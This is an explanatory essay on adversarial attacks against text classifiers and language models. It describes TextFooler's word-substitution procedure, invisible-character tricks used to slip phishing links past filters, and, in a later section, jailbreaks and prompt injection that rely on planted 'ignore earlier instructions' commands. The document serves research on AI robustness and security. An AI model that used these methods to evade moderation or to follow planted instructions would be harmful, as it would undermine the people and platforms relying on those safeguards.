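# Is imperceptible word substitution the right threat model for text robustness?

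## How word-substitution attacks work and what they assume

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Mail providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and social platforms use them to catch abuse. Researchers often train them to sort film reviews into positive and negative, because reviews are plentiful and the right label is usually obvious. The classifier computes a number for each label, which people read as its confidence in that label, and returns the label with the highest number.

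An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. An attacker can write one from scratch or alter an ordinary text that the model labels correctly. Research on text has mostly taken the second approach, and much of it studies the word-substitution attack, which only replaces some of the text's words with supposedly similar ones. The replacements can look trivial. In an example from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), changing "film" to "films" in a one-line review that starts "Skip the film" flips the label from a classifier built on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

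A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In the usual one for word substitution, the attacker wants any wrong label, can see the model's confidence values, and may swap a few words as long as nobody notices. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) object in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that people who evade hate-speech detectors need only get their message through, not hide their edits. The main argument for the usual threat model is that once testers fix the set of permitted changes, they can compare models fairly and can sometimes prove that no permitted change will work.

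### What "imperceptible" means in text

The requirement that changes be imperceptible came from research on images. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, an introduction from the widely used open-source attack library TextAttack, gives the standard example. A classifier correctly labels a photograph as a pig. Somebody adds faint, carefully chosen noise, and the classifier then labels the result an airliner with extremely high confidence, though a viewer cannot tell the two pictures apart.

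This works because an image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change each one slightly. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a cap on the total size of the change (its norm, in mathematical terms) is a decent stand-in for what the eye can detect. The cap also settles the right answer, because a picture of a pig must still show a pig if nobody can see the change.

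An attacker can't change a word by an arbitrarily small amount. There is no intermediate step between "film" and "movie", and anyone who compares the two versions will see which word changed. Morris and colleagues write that an indistinguishable change "lacks a clear analog in text". *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), describes the nearest thing to an exception, in which an attacker inserts characters that take up no space on the screen or replaces a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet. Those edits can be invisible to a reader, but they aren't word substitutions.

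Researchers kept the word "imperceptible" anyway, and they use it for three different things:

- Indistinguishable from the original: a reader with both versions side by side sees no difference. No word swap can satisfy this.
- Same in meaning: a reader may spot the difference, but the text still says what it said before.
- Not suspicious when read alone: a reader who never sees the original takes the text for something a person wrote.

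A word substitution can easily preserve a text's meaning but look suspicious, or change the meaning without looking suspicious. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning, but the line still reads well. Replacing "Shall I" with "Am I gonna" preserves the meaning, but no reader will believe Shakespeare wrote it. Whether an attacker needs to preserve meaning or avoid suspicion depends on the situation. People who download a pirated PDF know that somebody has tampered with the file and don't mind, so an attack on a piracy filter can work even if the text looks suspicious to them.

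Preserving a text's meaning doesn't always preserve its correct label. If a classifier has to tell Early Modern English from Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label but not the meaning. Asking directly about the label is cleaner, and *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) does so by treating validity (whether people still give the altered text its original label) and naturalness (whether they take it for unaltered human writing) as separate research questions.

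The papers that introduced the attacks tended not to distinguish between these. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) defines an "imperceptible perturbation" using the norm from image research, then interprets it for language as three requirements: no misspellings, correct grammar, and no significant shift in meaning. No human reader checks the text while an attack is running, so software has to enforce such requirements by proxy. Raina and Gales divide the proxies into rules about which swaps an attack may try and limits on how far the whole text may drift, as measured by another model. These rules and limits vary between attacks. Raina and Gales found that attack methods agreed little on which texts were easiest to attack, which they attribute to inconsistent definitions of imperceptibility. A claim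 that a model resists "imperceptible" changes therefore means little unless it specifies the attack.

### The set of permitted texts

A cleaner approach is to drop the appeal to perception and write down exactly what the attacker may submit. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, do this for a text X made up of L words, x₁ to x_L. Every word x in the vocabulary has a synonym set S(x), which is fixed in advance and includes x itself. The attacker may change at most R words, each to a member of its own synonym set. The perturbation set is everything the attacker can reach under those rules:

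S(X) = { X′ : X′ differs from X in at most R positions, and x′ᵢ ∈ S(xᵢ) for every i }

The attack succeeds if any text in S(X) gets a different label from X. The model has certified robustness on X if every text in S(X) provably gets the correct label.

Suppose each of the L words in a text has m alternatives, and an attack can change at most R words. There are C(L, k) ways to choose k words to change and mᵏ ways to replace them, so the set contains the sum of C(L, k) · mᵏ texts for k from 0 to R. For example, suppose a sentence has 20 words with 8 alternatives each, and at most 2 can change. The unchanged sentence counts as 1. One change gives 20 × 8 = 160 texts, and two changes give 190 pairs of positions times 64 combinations, or 12,160. The total is 12,321 texts, which a computer can try exhaustively.

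If there is no limit on changes, each of the 20 positions has nine options, which makes 9²⁰, or about 12 quintillion, texts. Checking them at a million texts a second would take nearly 400,000 years. Ye and colleagues mainly consider this unlimited case, R = L. Because checking every text is impractical for sets of realistic size, an attacker needs an efficient search, and a defender who wants a guarantee has to reason about the whole set at once.

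Under this definition, the attacker can't add a word, split one with a space, reorder a clause or append a sentence. Ye and colleagues build their synonym sets from word embeddings rather than human judgments. Embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways lie close together. Plain embeddings also put "fast" near "slow", so the researchers use embeddings adjusted by counter-fitting, an extra processing step that pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. Two words count as synonyms if their similarity in the adjusted embeddings is at least 0.8. Ye and colleagues expect all the resulting texts to mean the same to a reader, but later human studies give reason to doubt this.

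### TextFooler, step by step

Morris and colleagues describe an attack as a search with a goal and a set of constraints. TextAttack and Roth and colleagues divide the procedure into four parts: a goal, a transformation that proposes changes, constraints that throw some of them out, and a search method that decides what to try next. The best-known example is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It needs no knowledge of the model's internals. The attacker submits texts to the victim model, the model under attack, and gets back a label with confidence values. Then:

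1. *Rank the words.* TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the victim's confidence in the correct label falls. If confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.60 when "contrived" disappears (invented numbers), the importance of "contrived" is 0.35. If the deletion alone flips the label, the score also includes the gain in confidence for the new label. Function words such as "the" and "when" drop out of the ranking, since replacing them would wreck the grammar.
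2. *Draw candidates.* For the most important word, the program collects up to 50 of its nearest neighbors among counter-fitted embeddings, with a similarity of at least 0.7.
3. *Filter.* A candidate must be the same part of speech as the word it replaces. The whole sentence, with the candidate in place, must also stay close to the original according to a second model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare them.
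4. *Query the victim.* The program submits the text once for each surviving candidate.
5. *Stop or continue.* If some candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and the attack is over. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers confidence in the correct label most, provided there is one that lowers it, and moves on to the next word in the ranking. If it runs out of words, the attack has failed.

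One published example is a negative review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the recurrent neural network under attack labeled the result positive.

TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on long IMDB film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing 6.1% of the words. Papers report such results in two ways that are easy to confuse. Accuracy under attack counts all the test texts, while the attack success rate usually counts only those the model classified correctly before the attack. TextAttack gives an example with 200 reviews and an attack that edits letters, but the arithmetic is the same for word substitution. The model got 43 reviews wrong before the attack, which then succeeded on 128 of the other 157, a success rate of 81.5%. That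 left the model right on 29 of 200, an accuracy under attack of 14.5%. Calculated the same way, TextFooler's success rate on the IMDB reviews was about 85%.

Most of the attack's power comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same proportion of words but chose them at random, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on a set of short film reviews, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking. The sentence filter has a smaller effect. Removing it lowered accuracy on the short reviews further, to 6.2%, but made the replacements worse. In a review that compares something to "melrose place", the filtered attack changed "place" to "spot" and the unfiltered one changed it to "mise". The thresholds also matter, and accounts of them vary. Morris and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum word similarity as 0.5, which would admit many more swaps than 0.7.

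The search is greedy, so it settles one word at a time and never revisits a choice. When it fails, a successful combination may still exist in the perturbation set, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker limited to the same substitutions.

Other attacks follow this outline but find candidate words differently. PWWS (Ren and colleagues) takes them from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of synonyms. It can also replace a name with another of the same type, such as one place name with another, choosing one that is common in texts with a different label. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) has no synonym list and uses words that BERT predicts are likely at that position in the sentence. This produces fluent text, but it can change the meaning. Li and colleagues note that in "I like the cat", with "cat" hidden, "dog" fits just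 as well. They therefore leave the original word visible when they collect predictions, and for sentiment tasks they remove antonyms using a synonym resource.

All three methods date from the BERT era and were first used against convolutional and recurrent networks and BERT itself, each trained for a single task. Those models are small and old by 2026 standards, but researchers still use the attacks. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, use TextFooler and the dictionary-based attack SememePSO to test current "decision models", which return a choice or a score for an automated workflow instead of writing text. *WADBERT* (2026) applies TextFooler and BERT-Attack to a detector of web attacks. *ZeroGAR* (2026), a benchmark for models that classify nodes in networks, mostly uses a large language model to rewrite text, but adds TextFooler and PWWS because the rewrites may not be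 imperceptible enough. Researchers are also still designing new attacks on the same plan. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), for example, takes synonyms from neighboring embeddings and measures a word's importance by removing it.

### What the procedure takes for granted

A word-substitution attack starts with a text that someone else wrote and the model already labels correctly, and the attacker only edits it. TextAttack states that its attacks produce only altered versions of harmless inputs, and that inputs designed from scratch are adversarial examples too. The reported success rates therefore don't cover attackers who are free to write their own message.

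The change also has to be small, and testers usually assume it is too small to affect the correct label. They therefore give the altered text the original's label without asking anyone to relabel it. If the change does alter the correct answer, the test can count a correct response as an error. To check for this, Lan and colleagues had two other language models answer each altered item without seeing the original answer, and kept a success only if both gave that answer. Against the decision model Jev, TextFooler changed the answer on 83.8% of the multiple-choice knowledge questions that Jev had got right, but only 6.9% passed the check. On film-review sentiment, the figures were 30.6% and 12.2%. The lower figures probably exclude some genuine successes, because altered text can mislead the checking models too. Still, the gap on knowledge questions is so wide that the raw figure is close to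 useless there. Such a gap is plausible because changing one technical term in an exam question can easily change the answer.

The attacks also make an assumption about what the attacker can see. TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack all assume score access, meaning that the victim model returns its confidence values. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) still assume this in *RTD-Guard*, a method for detecting such attacks, and call it practical. With decision-only access, the attacker learns only the final answer, such as whether a post went up. Deleting one word from a long review usually leaves the label unchanged. With scores, the attacker can still see confidence fall from 0.95 to 0.91 and use the drop to rank that word's importance. With decisions only, nearly every deletion returns the same answer, so the attacker has almost no basis for the ranking that the attack mostly relies on.

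An attacker who relies on the model's scores must be able to query it many times. Against BERT, TextFooler needed an average of 60 queries for an SNLI example, where the attacked sentence is about 8 words long, 1,134 for an IMDB review, and 4,403 for a news article of about 885 words. BERT-Attack needed 454 on IMDB. In tests by Lan and colleagues, TextFooler averaged 329 queries per text and SememePSO 2,027. Few of these papers set a query budget, which limits how many queries an attack may make, so a high success rate may partly reflect a large number of queries.

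Finally, the attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. Even with only two labels, the direction of the error can matter a great deal. When Jin and colleagues attacked a fake-news detector, they found it easy to make real news look fake and much harder to make fake news look real. A single success rate averages the two, even though a propagandist wants to make fake news look real.

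### Four uses for adversarial texts

Whether these assumptions are faults depends on what the test is for. Chen and colleagues distinguish four roles for adversarial texts, and complain that most papers mix them up:

| Role | What the adversarial text is for |
|---|---|
| Security | Revealing practical dangers to models that face real attackers |
| Evaluation | Measuring how a model copes with varied input unlike its training data |
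| Explanation | Showing part of how a model reaches its decisions |
| Data augmentation | Adding altered texts to the training data to improve the model |

Data augmentation requires small changes because the developer trains the model on each altered text with the original's label, so a swap that changes the meaning puts a wrong label into the training data. Small edits also help explain a model's predictions, because if changing one word flips the label, the developer knows where to look. Evaluation needs varied texts that ordinary users might write, and good synonyms supply one kind of variety. Chen and colleagues accept that properly crafted substitution attacks serve all three purposes well. None of these purposes requires an attacker like the one in the threat model to exist.

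Score access suits these roles less well. A developer who is testing or improving a model normally has the model itself, and could use its internals to find weak points faster than any outsider. An outsider facing a moderation system usually sees only its decisions. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks that assume access only to confidence scores may have limited value for either group. That seems a little too strong, since a company may well test a model it rents from a supplier, and Jev, for example, returns probabilities to anyone who calls it. Chen and colleagues also concede in a footnote that some developers prefer to test from outside even when they have full access.

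Attacks have different priorities in the security role, where Chen and colleagues rank three goals first: evading the detector, preserving the harmful message, and using little computation and few queries. They rank small edits and good prose second, to be given up when they conflict with those goals. Quality still matters to them because fluent spam and fake news work better on human readers.

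## Threat analysis: what real attackers want

Raina and Gales state the usual assumption that "it is necessary for adversarial attacks to be imperceptible." Chen and colleagues object that people who evade a hate-speech detector have no reason to hide their edits. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) set a precedent for this objection in research on images. Their paper, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed well over fifty papers on defending machine-learning models, most of them image classifiers. Nearly all used the same rules. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may change it by no more than a fixed amount, and wins if the model then gets it wrong. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real attacker who fits the rules.

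### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five "action spaces" by what they may submit. The spaces differ in whether the attacker has to start from an input that somebody else chose, and in what must still be true of the input at the end. Spam is one of their examples, and the other text cases below are counterparts of their video, audio and face-recognition scenarios.

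| Action space | Who chooses the starting point | What must hold | A case in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Somebody else | Nobody can detect the change | A doctored contract that the reader can compare with the original |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Somebody else | It is still recognizably the same item | A repost of a banned manifesto |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | A person would take it for a real input | A fake review |
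| Content-constrained input | The attacker | It delivers a required message or payload | Spam, or abuse aimed at somebody |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker | Nothing | A prank to make a public classifier look foolish |

Their content-preserving attacker illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector. The video must still show the match, but the viewers are complicit and will tolerate cropping, a thick border or footage filmed from a television screen, which are the kinds of tricks real pirates use.

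Spammers have more freedom because they write the message themselves and have no original to preserve. Some want to get a particular message through the filter, while others will use any wording that sells the product.

Text attacks often have to meet more than one requirement. A phishing email must contain the attacker's link and look as if the bank sent it. A fake review must praise the product and sound like a customer wrote it. Neither attacker cares how close the wording is to some earlier email or review.

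Word substitution is closest to the content-preserving case, where the attacker starts from somebody else's text and has to keep its meaning. The test allows only near-synonyms, but a person reposting a banned manifesto has no reason to follow that restriction and can also cut paragraphs, misspell words or put a page of recipes at the front.

### The search for an attacker who must go unnoticed

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. They also examined the scenarios other papers had proposed. Putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down is an easier way to confuse self-driving cars than the subtle changes to the sign that researchers often imagined. A driver who wants to defeat traffic cameras can buy a spray that overexposes photographs of the license plate. Ordinary forgery would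 work better than tricking a cash machine into misreading a check, because a bank teller who looks at the image of the check will reverse the payment.

Attackers often benefit from being less conspicuous, because it gives them deniability and may let them use the same trick for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't find an inconspicuous change will try a conspicuous one or start from a different input. Suppose a filter resists every subtle edit but lets visibly mangled spam through. Spammers will send it mangled spam, but the filter will still get a perfect score on a test that permits only subtle edits.

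Gilmer and colleagues call their own scenarios sketches, and realistic examples may exist that they did not find. They ask only that anyone who studies a set of rules for the sake of security offer at least one realistic case that fits it. They also accept some limits on the attacker. They exempt *Adversarial classification*, a 2004 paper on spam by Dalvi and colleagues, because it gives a realistic reason for restricting how many features the attacker changes. Such a limit makes sense wherever each edit has a downside for the attacker.

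### What a small-change test can miss

In the same paper, Gilmer and colleagues tested how far robustness to small changes extends. They used the best defense at the time for MNIST, a collection of small grayscale pictures of handwritten digits. The defense, by Madry and colleagues, aimed to withstand a change of up to 0.3 in the brightness of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many researchers had tried and failed to break it under those rules. Gilmer and colleagues instead changed the background freely, leaving each digit and a narrow margin around it intact. People could still read the digits, but the defense's robustness was 0%. They also drew a line across the picture at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

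The equivalent in text would be to leave an insult unchanged and surround it with other words. A perturbation set made of word swaps doesn't include such text. Language models might be more robust than the digit classifier was, but the result shows that a model can do very well on small changes and have no protection against a larger, more obvious one.

Some attackers submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Any model with a nonzero error rate is vulnerable. Many of the defenses they reviewed made the model less accurate on unaltered inputs, and therefore easier to attack this way. Their example is "Not Hotdog", a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Twitter users with no apparent expertise fooled it with pictures of everyday objects, including a granola bar and a traffic cone.

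If a model errs on a share e of inputs, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n tries is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. Chen and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to recognize hateful and offensive tweets, and it reached 95.7% accuracy. If it also misses 4.3% of the abusive ones, somebody who sends 16 unrelated abusive tweets has about an even chance of getting one through. TextFooler averaged 78 queries per tweet on the same dataset. The calculation is rough, because one person's tweets tend to resemble each other and the miss rate for abuse may differ from the overall error rate. Sending different messages until one gets through doesn't help a harasser who wants to post a specific message, but it suits a spammer, who can resend the successful one in bulk.

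Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, dissents in his own subsection. He argues that for security, the total amount of error usually matters less than whether attackers can find errors easily, repeat them and expect them to work on other models. For example, one well-known attack changes each image by a single computed step. The images it can produce are a tiny fraction of all possible images, but they very probably include one that fools a typical undefended model. Goodfellow recommends that developers balance accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack based on the conditions they expect in use.

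Suppose a defense lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by c percentage points and raises it on attacked inputs by g points, and attackers supply a share p of all inputs. The defended model is more accurate overall if p · g > (1 − p) · c, which means p > c / (c + g). With a loss of 2 points and a gain of 20 (invented numbers), attackers would have to supply more than 9.1% of the inputs. For one real image defense in the paper, the threshold was 7.1%.

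Goodfellow is right that average error is a poor guide to security, since a spammer needs only one reliable flaw. But p counts only the attackers who use the kind of attack the defense resists. Even if half of all mail is spam, p is zero for a defense against synonym swaps if no spammer uses them. His argument is a good reason not to judge a defense by test error alone, but it doesn't make synonym swaps a realistic threat.

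### Four objections to attacks on text

Chen and colleagues apply this kind of analysis to text. They imagine someone who wants to post an offensive message on a site that screens posts automatically. This person wants to get past the detector and convey the message, and the standard attacks are poorly suited to those aims in four ways.

- *Score access.* Most attacks follow the model's confidence values or its internals, but the poster learns only whether the message went up.
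- *Imperceptibility.* The attacks limit how far the text may drift from the original, which the poster has no reason to care about.
- *Querying.* The attacks typically try hundreds of versions of a text on the victim model.
- *Expertise.* The attacks depend on synonym databases or language models, while people who post hate speech try simple tricks that require no knowledge of the field.

One of their examples shows how the restrictions can hurt an attack. Given a profane sentence about a toaster, PWWS replaced "toaster" with "wassailer" and "place" with "topographic", which turned the sentence into nonsense. The version they label a real-world attack has a space in the middle of the swear word and "peace" three times at the end, changes that anyone can see but that leave the sentence readable.

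The objections are not equally strong. Gilmer and colleagues support the one about queries when they note, in discussing images, that a social media site might ban a user at the first prohibited upload. But Goodfellow notes that different models can share errors. If they do, an attacker can build a substitute model, run all the queries on it with full access to its scores, and submit only the finished text to the real site. This takes resources and fails if the error doesn't carry over, but it weakens the objections about scores and queries when the attacker is a determined group.

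Attackers also need less expertise than they did in 2022. Open-source libraries package the published attacks, and anyone can now ask a chatbot to reword a message. But a chatbot can restructure the whole paragraph, so its users have even less reason to limit themselves to single-word swaps. The objection to imperceptibility applies regardless of the attacker's skill or resources, and it is the most damaging of the four objections.

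Chen and colleagues also object to the tasks researchers use to test their attacks. Of the eleven attack papers in their survey, only three included a task with an obvious adversary, such as detecting fake news or hate speech. The rest used only tasks like judging the sentiment of reviews or sorting news by topic. Few people have a motive to make a classifier label a film review positive when human readers can still tell it is negative.

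Their ranking of attackers' goals comes with a way to measure each one:

| Goal | Measure | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the detector | Attack success rate | First |
| Preserve the harmful meaning | Validity, as judged by people | First |
| Save computation and queries | Number of queries | First |
| Change little | Number of character edits | Second |
| Write well | Fluency score and grammar errors | Second |

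The meaning an attacker has to preserve depends on the task. An abusive message must still convey the insult, spam must still convey the offer or the scam, and a leak must still reveal the confidential facts, but everything else in the text can change.

Chen and colleagues concede that fluent spam and fake news work better on readers. This is a bigger concession than it seems, because fluency plausibly matters to the attacker in three of the five security tasks they propose: fake news, fake reviews and spam. A fake review that gets past the filter but convinces no shoppers is useless to its writer, so a natural style can hardly be a secondary goal.

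### Who reads the text?

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* builds its case on fake news, phishing and hate speech, which have to work on people once they are past the filter. The paper therefore requires text aimed at human readers to be both valid and natural, and dismisses anything else as no real threat. Hate speech fails if nobody finds it hateful, and a phishing email fails if its vocabulary is so odd that the recipient suspects a machine wrote it. In the paper's main example, an attack gets a fake news story past a detector by changing its proper names, but the new names include a nonexistent "Donald Hobo", so no reader would take the story seriously.

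Both sides agree that validity matters, since Chen and colleagues also rank preserving the message among the top goals. They disagree about naturalness, and which side is right depends on who reads the text.

Some readers are accomplices, such as members of a forum that trades in banned goods. They want to understand the post and know why its spelling is strange, so they need validity and don't care about naturalness. The same goes for bystanders who come across somebody's leaked address. They have no stake in the attack, but they will recognize the address even with symbols between the digits.

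Other readers are targets, and whether clumsy edits matter depends on what the attacker wants to do to them. Phishing, fake reviews and fake news depend on deception, so clumsy edits can ruin them. Abuse doesn't depend on deception, because the victim of a misspelled slur still understands it, and it hurts no less when the attempt to evade the filter is obvious. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* leaves out attacks that alter individual letters, because people spot them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them. That is a fair reason to ignore such attacks in phishing emails, but not in abuse.

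Hiding edits from a moderator does little for an attacker who posts abuse, because a moderator who reads the post will remove it for being abusive whether or not the edits show. Edits that leave the message clear enough to hurt its target also leave it clear enough for the moderator to recognize. Hiding the edits helps mainly when a text is objectionable because of who wrote it and why. A paid review, for example, can look exactly like an honest one, so strange wording may be the moderator's only clue. Inconspicuous edits can also keep a post from reaching a moderator if they stop other users from reporting it. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that inconspicuous attacks can last longer, which matters more to an attacker who plans to reuse a trick than to one who wants to post a single insult.

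Sometimes nobody reads the text. A malicious web request only has to work on the server, and some words are added to a page only to influence its search ranking. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* exempts systems that neither involve nor affect people, and says the right criteria depend on the use and the threat model, so its position is compatible with the one it seems to oppose. People in its survey often noticed the substitutions, which counts against word substitution mainly as a way to deceive people.

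These readers, such as a phishing victim reading an email or a shopper reading a review, normally don't have the original text to compare. A deceiver needs text that doesn't look suspicious when read alone, and the number of words that differ from the original is at best a rough proxy for that.

### Changes that really are invisible

A few attackers do need the visible text to stay exactly the same, and they have a better method than synonyms. Computers store text as numeric codes, and different sequences of codes can look the same on a screen. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov et al., 2021) exploited this with invisible characters, lookalike letters, and control codes that reorder or delete displayed text. One such change could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and three could effectively break most of the models tested. The method worked on commercial systems from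 Microsoft and Google and required no assumptions about the underlying model.

Such changes are imperceptible in the strict sense, which research on images borrowed from human vision, and they leave the author's wording intact. If moderators rely on machine translation to read a post inciting violence, hidden characters can spoil the translation while the intended readers see nothing odd. Phishers have also used this method. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), the security company Avanan discovered in late 2018, a few months after Gilmer and colleagues published their search, that attackers were getting malicious links past Microsoft's filters by putting zero-width characters inside them. Invisibility probably helped these attackers but wasn't strictly necessary, since some people will click on an odd-looking link.

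Teaching provides a stricter case. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes hiding text in an assignment brief so that an instructor can tell when a student has pasted the brief into a chatbot and handed in the reply. The instructor wants every visible character to stay the same. The paper rejects methods that hide information in word choice, including substitutions that fit the context, because they alter the wording. So word substitution can't meet the requirement even when a change really does need to be indistinguishable.

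The defense also differs. Boucher and colleagues recommend cleaning the input before the model reads it, as conventional software does. A filter that strips or converts suspicious characters can remove many of these changes with no change to the model, but it can't remove synonym substitutions. Cleaning can also damage legitimate text, because Indic scripts and emoji use some invisible characters. Robustness to synonyms doesn't guarantee robustness to hidden characters, so developers have to test for the two separately.

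### When the attacker writes the whole input

Limiting how much an attacker can change an input is meant to keep the right answer the same, as well as to hide the changes. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why many attacks on chat models don't need a limit to keep the answer fixed. The right label for an image depends on the picture, but a chat model should never produce certain harmful outputs, such as instructions for building explosives, whatever the user types. An attack that produces one of these outputs succeeds no matter what the prompt looks like, and there is no original text for the prompt to resemble.

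In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) treat the attacker as a user who constructs the worst input they can. An input that gets past the model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. The user is also the one who reads the reply, so they don't need to hide the attack from anyone, except perhaps the company's monitoring. Successful jailbreaks have included role-play, very long prompts and strings of gibberish, none of which would pass for a small edit to an existing text. Carlini and colleagues also found that the automated text attacks of the time were too weak to show whether a model was safe, since brute force found harmful inputs where those attacks had failed.

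In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or document, hoping that a model reading it for somebody else will follow them instead of doing its task. The attacker can't control the user's request but can write the planted text freely. Rando and colleagues note that most such attacks are manually written commands to ignore earlier instructions, and that they often work. Whether the planted text must look innocent again depends on who reads it. An agent may fetch a web page that no person ever opens, but an email may reach both its recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

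Hidden characters could help in the second case, but the model may need help decoding them. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on instructions that people couldn't see. With neither a hint about the hidden text nor a tool for running code, the models followed them at most 1.1% of the time. With a code tool and decoding instructions, the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding reached 98 to 100%. An attacker who controls only a web page or an email can't normally supply those decoding instructions.

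When a company uses a language model to label posts or answer multiple-choice questions, the right answer still depends on the input, so a tester still has to make sure that an edit hasn't changed it. With jailbreaks and prompt injection, there is no label for a limit on word changes to protect, and real attackers don't follow such a limit.

Rando and colleagues argue that when any input is allowed, researchers struggle to compare two defenses, or even to agree on what counts as an attack. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage gets harmful text back but has not found a new weakness. Researchers could define bounded versions of the problem, such as jailbreaks that add a prefix of fixed length or make limited changes to a sentence, but they have mostly avoided doing so. Rando and colleagues think work on real security can be valuable even when the problem is loosely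 defined, provided the harm is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, formally defined problems, like the small pixel changes studied in image research. They want every paper to state which of these aims it has.

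## Formal results: what a fixed set of substitutions makes possible

The best argument for substitution tests is that they can be useful for basic research even if no real attacker follows their rules. Ian Goodfellow made this argument for images a month before he and Gilmer published their critique. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) describes the standard game, in which an attacker makes a change of limited size to a correctly labeled picture, as a toy. He calls it the fruit fly of the field because it is clear and difficult enough for basic research, though irrelevant to most practical purposes.

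An unsolved research problem can be worth working on even if it poses no threat. A model that labels a review differently when "film" becomes "films" has made a mistake, even if nobody gains from it. Goodfellow adds that defenders have found even the simplified problem extremely hard to solve, and a model that can't handle a small, fixed set of changes is unlikely to handle every change. Gilmer and colleagues accept this, and their critique exempts researchers who study small changes for reasons other than security, such as making models generalize better.

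Many papers claim more than that. Ye and colleagues, for example, call provable defenses against synonym swaps critically important "for security reasons". Goodfellow's argument supports their mathematics but not their claim about security.

### Labels without annotators

Goodfellow starts from the practical problem of labeling test inputs that are in no dataset. Paying people to label every attack is slow and expensive, so testers usually give each altered input the original's label, a shortcut known as label propagation.

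With label propagation, nobody has to read the altered texts, which saves a lot of work. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) compares seven ways of training a text classifier, using two kinds of network, two datasets and three attacks, with 1,000 attacked texts per combination. That makes 84,000 altered texts, and each further training method would add 12,000.

On this view, the permitted changes should be as large as possible, provided the right answer stays the same. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the changes have to be imperceptible, and would test models on every possible input if he could label them all.

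How testers measure the size of a change therefore matters. Goodfellow illustrates this with handwritten digits. The closest pair of different digits he found, a 4 and a 9, are 2.83 apart in straight-line distance, while random noise that leaves a 4 legible moves it by 4.8. A limit on straight-line distance that allows the noise would also let an attacker turn some 4s into 9s. A limit on how far any single pixel may change works better, because the noise changes no pixel by more than 0.3, while turning one digit into another changes at least one pixel by 0.76 or more.

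The number of changed words has the same weakness as straight-line distance, because adding "not" can reverse a review's verdict, while replacing twenty words with good synonyms doesn't change it. Ye and colleagues' main setting lets the attacker change every word, but only to a listed synonym, which is closer to limiting how much each pixel can change. In this setting, label propagation works only if the words listed in the synonym table are interchangeable.

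### Equal limits and a worst case

Fixed limits also make comparisons between defenses fairer. An attack that may change a fifth of the words is usually stronger than one limited to a twentieth, so a defense tested against the weaker attack can look better than it is. If two defenses face the same perturbation set, the difference in their scores comes from the defenses or from how hard the attackers searched.

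A fixed set of substitutions also gives "worst case" a definite meaning. A model passes on a text only if it correctly labels every version the substitutions allow. If the attacker may submit anything, as in the test set attack, the attacker can use any input the model gets wrong, so every imperfect model scores zero. Gilmer and colleagues themselves ask for rules under which neither side always wins.

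Testers usually can't compute worst-case accuracy directly, but they can bound it. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The lower bound is certified accuracy, the share of test texts on which the model is right and provably stays right. If, hypothetically, a model has 60% accuracy under attack and 45% certified accuracy, its worst-case accuracy is between 45% and 60%.

The lower bound matters because attackers can adapt. Goodfellow points out that the defender usually wins if the attacker moves first, because the defender can train on the attacks, but if the defender moves first, the attacker can study the defense and look for a way around it. Gilmer and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner broke many published methods for detecting adversarial images this way. A proven bound holds against every attack within the set it covers, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

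### Interval bound propagation

Ye and colleagues credit the first certificates against word substitution to two 2019 papers, one by Robin Jia and colleagues and the other by Po-Sen Huang and colleagues. Both papers used interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each number inside a network could take.

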